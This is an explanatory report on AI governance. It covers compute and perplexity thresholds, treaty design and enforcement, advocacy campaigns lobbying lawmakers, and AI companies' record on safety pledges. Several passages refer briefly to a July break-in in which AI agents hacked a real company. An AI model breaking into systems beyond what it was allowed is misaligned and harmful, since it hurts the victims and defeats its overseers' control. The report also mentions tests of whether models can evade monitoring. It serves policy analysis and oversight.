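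IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report from a Chinese technology news site, says that Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, believes the 10^26 threshold left the July break-in by OpenAI's agents outside the scope of regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, the same figure as in Sanders and Casar's bill. At a rate of sixfold a year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would be offset in less than 16 months.

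backslashN's Shortform (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking computation. One such plan would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them was monitored. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest ones may well have used more. That makes the news less alarming for MIRI's draft, whose ban starts at 10^24 operations, but the margin is still smaller than the drafters would have thought. If a frontier capability takes 3 × 10^25 operations today rather than 10^26, every date in the table moves about eight months earlier.

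### What could replace it

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies promise not to go below an agreed pretraining loss until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, called a token. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Its pretraining loss is the average over a large sample, and better models have lower losses. Pachocki prefers the term *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

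Unlike a count of operations, this measure reflects better algorithms, because a more efficient method lowers the loss. Its main weakness is that it ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success. Kaplan made this point with figures reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

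A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite and it passes any limit. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Even honest companies' results are hard to compare, Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

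Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep improving their algorithms without being able to apply them to larger models. The improvements would accumulate, and anyone who stole them or broke the agreement could advance very quickly. They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow development now and companies could add further limits later. Larsen and colleagues would prefer it to cover research on algorithms too, a position close to the most contested article of MIRI's draft.

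Kaplan wants several measures together, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, checks on how much AI is accelerating research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. Companies would also wait for a time before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. These measures track the danger more closely than a count of operations does. But outsiders cannot check them without the company's help, and tests come too late if the model should not have been trained at all.

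Inspectors can still use a register of chips to identify which organisations could train a powerful model, even when the number of operations used to train a model no longer shows whether it is dangerous. A workable treaty would probably use chips to decide where inspectors go, and tests and records of AI-led research to decide what a company may do next. As the table shows, even this limited use of chips gets harder each year unless algorithms stop improving.

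### Why join, and why stay?

A government has an obvious reason to join if it believes nobody could control superintelligence, and *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) relies on that belief. MIRI's draft adds a material incentive for governments that are less sure. Only members could own or operate large numbers of AI chips, and they would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to non-members. Non-members could still rent monitored computing power from members, unless the members decided to stop that too. These restrictions give most countries a strong reason to join, since almost none can make the chips themselves. The incentive is weaker for China, which is developing its own supply chain and is one of the two countries whose membership the agreement needs.

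Joining an agreement would mean the United States giving up its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. It infers that American companies could slow down somewhat without losing first place, because their rivals would then have less to copy. If so, Washington could regulate alone and may not need a treaty. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic and think a Chinese company would catch up only about six months after a complete American halt.

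US policymakers may never feel far enough ahead in AI to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the country would need, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that policymakers respond to fears about China that the evidence often does not support. A treaty could help, since inspections would replace some guesses with facts. But officials who suspect a secret Chinese advantage are also likely to suspect that inspectors have missed it.

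Penalties will not deter a government that expects an enormous gain from cheating, unless it is almost certain to be caught. Suppose it values a successful secret project at 10 and counts the punishment for getting caught as a loss of 30. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile when 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 30*p*, so when *p* is below 25%. If the government values superintelligence at 1,000 and the punishment stays the same, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above 97%. Trade sanctions and visa bans, which MIRI's draft provides for, may therefore prevent minor violations without stopping a secret project to build superintelligence.

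The draft is therefore also designed to make a secret or sudden attempt fail. Chips in a few known places are easier for other countries to disable, and a cap on production leaves a defector with fewer of them. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must cooperate while the others make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. As a last resort, members could launch limited cyber or military attacks on a facility. The drafters argue that countries might do this anyway, and that a treaty would at least restrict when and how.

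These provisions are weakest against the two founders, the United States and China. The Executive Council approves challenge inspections and acts only by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Other members also could not easily take chips away from either founder if it decided to leave, because both have nuclear weapons. The agreement would last between the two countries only as long as each believed that racing was worse.

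MIRI does not expect either government to sign such a text soon, and proposes building up to one in steps. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on each other's critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would agree to binding limits only after testing inspection methods together. Arms control has usually advanced in such steps, but slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty in 1991. If algorithms improved sixfold a year for nine years, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations would take 10^19.

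## How do organisers turn signatures into commitments?

Neither the United States nor China is close to signing a treaty like MIRI's, so campaigners spend most of their effort building support for one. "International Norm Dynamics and Political Change", a 1998 article by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how support for such standards of behaviour grows and spreads between countries.

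In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a few committed advocates first try to persuade governments that some practice is wrong. Many of these efforts fail. If enough governments are persuaded, the norm reaches a tipping point, after which others adopt it largely because they want to be seen as respectable. Eventually the norm becomes part of law and professional habit, and hardly anyone argues about it. Finnemore and Sikkink thought the tipping point rarely came before about a third of the world's states had adopted a norm, which would now be more than 60. Some states also matter more than others. If 60 countries banned superintelligence without the United States and China, the leading developers could carry on.

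No proposal to restrict frontier AI has that many governments behind it, so the campaigns are still at the stage of persuasion.

### What each part of a campaign is for

A short text lets people sign for different reasons. Team Human, a campaign led by online video creators, asks for a global slowdown in a two-sentence statement about AI outpacing human control. On the campaign's website, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, one creator says she signed to protect the environment, another says she wants to fight misinformation, and a third says AI agents hacked a real company in July.

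Well-known signatories lend authority to a claim that most people cannot judge for themselves. Lists that include political opponents, such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, show politicians that they can support the demand without joining the other side.

Organisers also try to publish when officials are meeting. Maria Ressa announced the red lines call during a high-level week at the UN. In February 2026, as the AI summit in New Delhi opened, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath urged Britain to seek an international moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, which cited FLI's statement of the previous October. Organisers can use news in the same way. When an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September with a warning about extinction, Miotti called the outcry "a prime opportunity" to start work on a ban.

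Organisers deliver the signatures to somebody who can act on them, then follow up by suggesting what that person can do. A British parliamentarian once interrupted a briefing by Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, to ask what action to take, explaining that "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now raises next steps earlier in each meeting.

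In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, a petition's text, signatories and timing help advocates persuade the first supporters. Delivery and follow-up are meant to bring the tipping point closer by showing hesitant officials who has already joined.

### Breadth against precision

Precise demands are easier to enforce, but it is harder to get people to sign them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the July 2026 staff letter for handling this trade-off as well as it could. Its drafters asked only for preparations and did not spell out the worst dangers, so employees could sign even if they doubted that anyone should slow down yet.

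A vague statement makes it harder for officials to decide later what the signatories meant. Team Human's statement gives no speed limit, threshold or date. The campaign's website proposes tracking AI chips and creating a watchdog like the IAEA, but people sign only the statement. A legislator who receives 5,000 signatures therefore does not know how many signatories want chips tracked.

ControlAI has tried to get round the problem by asking for a little at first and more later.

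### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began approaching British lawmakers in late 2024. By mid-May 2025 it had briefed more than 70, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Most knew AI only from occasional use of a chatbot. An MP typically has three to five staff, who are busy with constituents' problems, so many lawmakers welcomed a 45-minute explanation.

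ControlAI asked each lawmaker to support a three-paragraph statement that cites the 2023 warning about extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". One in three of the lawmakers signed, although parliamentary staff had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

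By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings and the statement had over 100 supporters (*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*). The first 70 briefings brought in about 25 supporters, and the list grew by at least 75 during the next 70. She says the change came when the statement reached 40 to 50 supporters. From then on, supporters introduced their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to sign once they saw people they trusted on the list.

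lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counts 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, including 93 at Westminster, after just over 160 meetings. About 48.5% of lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, meetings would account for roughly 80 supporters, so some 40 or more must have signed by other routes, such as email.

This resembles a small tipping point. Fifty people are fewer than one in twenty of the country's lawmakers, and a third would be more than 500. Growth also seems to have slowed, as *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at "more than 125" in late July. García Martínez herself credits part of the earlier growth to sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI. Events have helped campaigners elsewhere too. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches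 Farther* reports that Nate Soares of MIRI used to struggle for attention in Washington, but after the July break-in and Coxon's resignation, at least six members of Congress dropped in on a meeting he had arranged with one member.

ControlAI's supporters then had more specific requests to consider.

| Date in 2026 | Request | Public supporters |
|---|---|---|
| By 5 May | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 lawmakers, 93 of them at Westminster |
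| 18 March | Emergency powers to shut down data centres and AI systems | 11 MPs |
| 11 September | A ban on superintelligence and a global treaty | More than 70 MPs and peers |

The March amendment had few names partly because only MPs could sponsor it. Its sponsors came from several parties and included the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell and the Conservative former science minister George Freeman (Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). The September letter is more surprising, because it asked for a ban, a far stronger demand than regulation, and still had at least three-quarters as many Westminster names as the statement had in May. The letter's signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, as Stan reports. The two lists may not contain the same people, and the July break-in probably made a ban easier to support.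 Even so, a precise demand seems to lose less support when people have already taken a first public step.

ControlAI's influence on what backbenchers did is well documented. It helped to draft the amendment and wrote Sobel's bill, and a peer named the group during a Lords debate on superintelligence in January (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such involvement is not unusual, because lawmakers with few staff need somebody to do this work. An MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety thanked two people from PauseAI, a protest group, for helping to prepare it (Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*).

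Its influence on ministers is harder to show. The September letter also asked Andy Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Burnham later promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He said his concern came from conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. His promise matched one of the letter's requests, but the four guardrails he proposed do not include a ban.

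lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judges it among the fastest at recruiting lawmakers. It gained about 94 a year with roughly three staff working on Parliament, against 45 a year for Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill. lgonza belongs to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and discloses this. The comparison also measures names rather than laws. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, a smaller commitment than ControlAI's statement. But around 200,000 people also wrote to their MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails by May 2026, which lgonza estimates brought in five to ten supporters.

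The bigger obstacle may be that ControlAI mostly meets people who do not run the government. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI, by lgonza's count, while ControlAI had about one.

The group has started using the same method abroad. One employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary committees there held hearings on superintelligence, where Miotti and others testified (Andrea Miotti, in *ControlAI's 2025 impact report*). In the United States, whose agreement any treaty would need, a slightly larger team briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices over a similar period.

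### Team Human and the video creators

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which published the 2023 extinction statement, is now helping to recruit the general public. More than 60 creators launched Team Human with CAIS's support on 3 October 2026, according to the center's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. They include Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer with 83 million YouTube subscribers, and the science channel Kurzgesagt. Several published videos explaining their fears and asked viewers to sign.

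Team Human collects signatures and then takes them to lawmakers, whereas ControlAI's García Martínez speaks to a lawmaker before asking for a signature. CAIS promised to deliver Team Human's signatures in Washington and Brussels during the autumn.

The campaign's most prominent number is the creators' combined total of over 300 million subscribers. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this total counts subscriptions, not individual people or signatures. Someone who follows five of the channels is counted five times, and many subscribers live outside the United States and the EU or are too young to vote.

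If one subscription in a thousand produced a signature, and every signer lived in the United States, the petition would have 300,000 names, or about 690 for each of the 435 congressional districts. A representative might notice 690 constituents, particularly if some also telephoned, but they would be about one in a thousand of the district's residents. The postal codes that the campaign collects therefore matter more than the worldwide total, because politicians can use them to see how many signers live locally.

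The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and its allies are also trying to reach people who do not read about AI policy. CAIS announced in the same month that it had held a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes and co-hosted a retreat for actors and media executives. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for experienced creators, and payments for social media posts about the danger of AI.

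### Petitions to Parliament

The UK government responds to any petition on Parliament's website that reaches 10,000 signatures, and MPs consider it for debate at 100,000. Anyone can start a petition, but unlike an open letter, it must make a clear demand. Parliament's staff rejected *Prevent the development of artificial general super intelligence*, which called for an international coalition, because they could not tell what action the government or Parliament was meant to take.

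Petitions about extinction have drawn few signatures. A 2023 request for a global moratorium on AI development closed with 145 (Parallel Parliament, *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology*). A 2026 petition for a global ban on superintelligence had 63 at one point before its September deadline (Woolley, *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*). These counts are weak evidence of public opinion, since a petition without an organisation behind it seldom reaches many people.

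Petitions about images and copyright have done much better. One, with 14,343 signatures, asked the government to ban AI-generated images, video and audio to protect the public from misinformation and creative workers from losing their jobs (Parallel Parliament, *Ban the use of AI for image, video and audio creation*, 2025). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answered on 16 February 2026 that it had no plans for such a ban, which it said would block the benefits of AI. It pointed to existing data protection and online safety laws, and to a ban on "nudification" tools that the government had already announced.

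Another petition, for a law making AI companies disclose their training data, also passed 10,000 signatures. Ministers replied that they would consider the idea in a review they had announced in March (ACID's *Government responds to petition on AI to protect creators' rights*). ACID, a design industry group that supports the petition, concluded that it needed 100,000 for anyone to take it seriously. Both replies publicly explained existing policy, which is useful for holding a minister to account later, but neither contained a new commitment.

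### Do famous names change minds?

García Martínez believes that signatures help her make the case to lawmakers. If she tells them that AI could cause extinction, they ask her to prove it, so she hands them the 2023 statement and lets them read the signatures. Some remark that Bill Gates signed it, and she can then explain why the people building AI are worried.

Her account of what happens in briefings is credible, but she had no comparison group. To measure the effect of the names, she would have had to give similar lawmakers the same briefing without the names. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, described earlier, did compare groups, but they tested how news about catastrophe affected ordinary adults, not how endorsements affect politicians.

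Learning what experts think does not necessarily make people want a law, which may be why ControlAI asks lawmakers for a public commitment during its meetings with them. In a 2024 experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues told some participants that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message substantially improved people's estimates of how far scientists agree (by 0.47 standard deviations), but it raised their own belief in climate change by only about a tenth of a standard deviation or less and did not directly increase support for public action. Most participants were already familiar with climate change, so an expert warning about AI might have a larger effect.

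### Who pays, and who objects

According to The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the campaigns, CAIS has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics accuse groups with such funding of astroturfing, or presenting an organised campaign as spontaneous. Team Human says that none of its creators took money to join. It acknowledges that CAIS separately sponsors some videos on AI safety, which creators are supposed to label.

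The charge is stronger against Irreplaceable, an American group that launched in August 2026 and planned student walkouts at more than 100 colleges. It advertised organising jobs at $2,000 a week and named no donors, and one of its strategists also works for CAIS (Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*). Paying organisers is normal, and students who walk out may be sincere, but the public cannot judge a funder's motives without knowing who the funder is.

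Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* makes the same complaint about election spending. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent, passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to political action committees. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who openly gave $500,000, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

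ControlAI's backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*), who is also a major investor in Anthropic. In *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, Sayer Ji (2026) treats this as evidence of a hidden interest. Ji corrected the headline claim in November to say that ControlAI wrote the British bill but was only consulted on the American one. That leaves the narrower complaint that neither sponsor's press materials disclosed who wrote the legislation, although Sobel thanked ControlAI in the Commons.

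Tallinn is unlikely to have a commercial motive, because he wants a moratorium on training new models, which would stop Anthropic from building its next one (HotNews.ro's *Avertisment al unuia dintre principalii investitori ai companiei Anthropic*). Mowshowitz rejects the related charge that talk of extinction is marketing. He says that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing extinction, and that some employees have resigned so they could speak about it.

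Campaigners also point to their opponents' money. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, and reports that technology companies and investors were raising up to $200 million for the 2026 elections. This comparison puts the campaigns' budgets in proportion but doesn't resolve the complaint about secrecy, because American law requires the companies to register their lobbyists while the donors behind Public First Action can remain anonymous.

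## Do companies keep the safety pledges they sign?

ControlAI and similar groups campaign for laws because they doubt that companies will keep promises nobody can enforce. The record since 2023 partly supports that doubt. Most of the largest AI developers have published the safety policies they promised, although some did so late. They have been less willing to stand by their most demanding promise, to stop building or releasing a model if they cannot control its risks. By July 2026, four leading companies had weakened their versions of it.

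### The White House commitments

Biden's White House obtained the first major set of promises in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities, a practice known as red-teaming;
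- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and dishonest employees;
- reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to mark audio and images as AI-generated;
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests;
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
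- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies agreed to start following the pledges immediately and to continue until regulations covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so, read literally, it did not cover GPT-4 or any other existing product. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. It created no system for checking whether any company complied.

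*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. For the promise on risks to society, for example, the four indicators are whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company got a point for each indicator that documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of them and settled the rest with their co-authors.

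The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none got more than two of the three available points. The average for this promise is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section. Only the lower figure can be right, because five companies with at most two points each could not raise the average above 21%. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding people who report vulnerabilities. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, at 92%, but half of them made no audio or image models, and most of that half got full marks automatically.

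These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the promise on reporting obliged them to publish anything. A company that guarded its model weights well but didn't disclose it would score zero, even though it might have good security reasons for keeping quiet. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

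The study also cannot show whether the promises changed any company's behaviour. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but would probably have done so anyway as advertising. The seven original signatories scored 69% on average, while the eight that joined in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the promises were a better fit for what the first group was already doing. They recommend that future pledges specify what counts as fulfilment and require a public progress report, for instance after six months.

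### The Seoul commitments

The promises that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 were easier to check, because each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and describe what the company would do if it failed to do so. The companies also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

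The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information. They could also change their approaches if they published their reasons.

Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20. The evaluator METR tracks which companies have published a framework. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed the following in December 2025.

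| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

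Ten of the original sixteen had therefore done what they promised, at least on paper. Some of the others might reply that the commitments cover only models that match the most advanced ones, and that they make no such models. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* had already reported that no Chinese company had fulfilled the commitments, but it also described compliance elsewhere as patchy.

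Observers have disagreed even about whether a company has a framework. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as having published one and started to implement it. METR found none a month later, and neither did FLI in July 2026. The 2025 document also records xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's survey answers. By the following summer, FLI had concluded that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision.

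### The AI Safety Index

That later assessment comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms and whistleblowing. The two areas most relevant to the Seoul promises are the quality of a company's safety framework and "existential safety", which includes its plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

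| Company | Signed at Seoul | Overall grade | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | D |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | Yes | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F | F |

Whether a company signed the pledge at Seoul does not predict these grades well. Alibaba Cloud ranked above two signatories, xAI and Mistral, without having signed. Mistral still had no full safety framework 16 months after the deadline.

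The grades don't measure compliance, since most of the indicators go beyond what companies promised. Like Wang and colleagues' scores, they give credit for disclosure, and ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing alone. FLI is also not a neutral examiner, because it organised the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, and the panel includes Stuart Russell, who signed both. A less worried panel might have given higher grades. But anyone can use the companies' own documents to check the index's most damaging finding, which is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if they approached certain dangers.

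### Did Google break its promise over Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it normally describes a model's safety tests. On 29 August the protest group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust". The main dates come from TIME and from PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

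| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental", and within days offers it to all free users |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no model card because the release is experimental |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card that mentions no outside testers |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page report, which mentions outside testers but does not name them |
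| 7 July | The British government answers a parliamentary question about Google's compliance |
| 29 August | The parliamentarians publish their letter, and Google names several testers |

In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), parliamentarians argued that a model anyone can use has been deployed, whatever the company calls it. They said Google had broken its promise to explain how governments take part in testing by refusing to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute had been involved. They asked for a clear definition of deployment, a timetable for future safety reports, the names of outside testers, and the dates of their tests.

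Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It had said in April that it tested the model internally before release, according to Fortune (2025). In August it told TIME that the testers included the AI Security Institute and three private organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It acknowledged that the institute received the model only after release.

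The text of the commitments supports each side on different points. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment, and nobody has shown that Google failed to do so. They also promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which does not oblige them to give a government early access. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this part of the commitments.

The accusation about transparency is stronger. Google did not explain the government's role until five months after the model's release, even though reporters had asked. The Seoul text sets no deadline for an explanation, but one that comes so late is of little use to someone deciding whether to trust the model. Google offered the product to hundreds of millions of people, so the "experimental" label is a weak excuse.

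The government could have settled whether Google had complied, but the minister Feryal Clark did not say. In her answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), she said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that it welcomed Google's latest safety framework.

Other companies had similar lapses. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, and OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group chose Google because its AI laboratory is in London.

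### Companies rewrite their own rules

The Seoul commitments leave each company to set its own thresholds and safeguards, so it can relax them without formally withdrawing from anything.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to add stricter safeguards if a model became capable of something like helping someone make a biological weapon, and to pause if the safeguards were not ready. It did introduce one set of stricter safeguards in May 2025, including software that blocks dangerous answers about weapons.

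In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause and gave several reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Its staff often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models existed by the time they finished. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later models, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

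Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing safeguards but moved stronger protection for model weights to the industry-wide recommendations. It also promised to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals that it does not treat as binding, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

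Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already thought a pause unlikely. They point out that the promise was always conditional, because a footnote in the older policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could mean stopping work. They think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. Their main worries are that Anthropic still largely grades itself and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

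The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher and want Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause. In the institute's index, Stuart Russell said that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is "demonstrably unsafe".

Both judgements can be right, because Williams and Freund compare the new policy with what Anthropic would probably have done otherwise, while the reviewers compare it with what the company had promised. The change is hard to defend under the Seoul commitments. Signatories could revise their approaches if they explained why, and Anthropic explained its change at length. But they also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. A policy that allows a company to publish a report on an unacceptable risk and then proceed anyway does not keep that promise.

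OpenAI had already made its policy conditional on competitors. It used to say that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version, OpenAI could release a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The change for "high" models is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI used to rate the risk that remained after safeguards and now rates the model's capability before them. The exception for rivals does weaken the policy, since one careless company could free everyone else from the rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also allows the company's leaders to reject the advice of its internal safety group.

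Not every revision has weakened a company's pledges. In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised its security standard to cover dishonest insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement overall, but still reliant on the company's own judgement.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of its framework (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)). The pause fits the existing framework, which requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "critical" threshold. But OpenAI paused only after the July break-in, the kind of event the framework was supposed to prevent.

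### From pledges to law

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the FLI index that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. Companies have continued to sign new pledges, including some about outside evaluators in September 2026 and those in the Paris Call that November. California, New York and the EU have turned parts of the earlier pledges into law.

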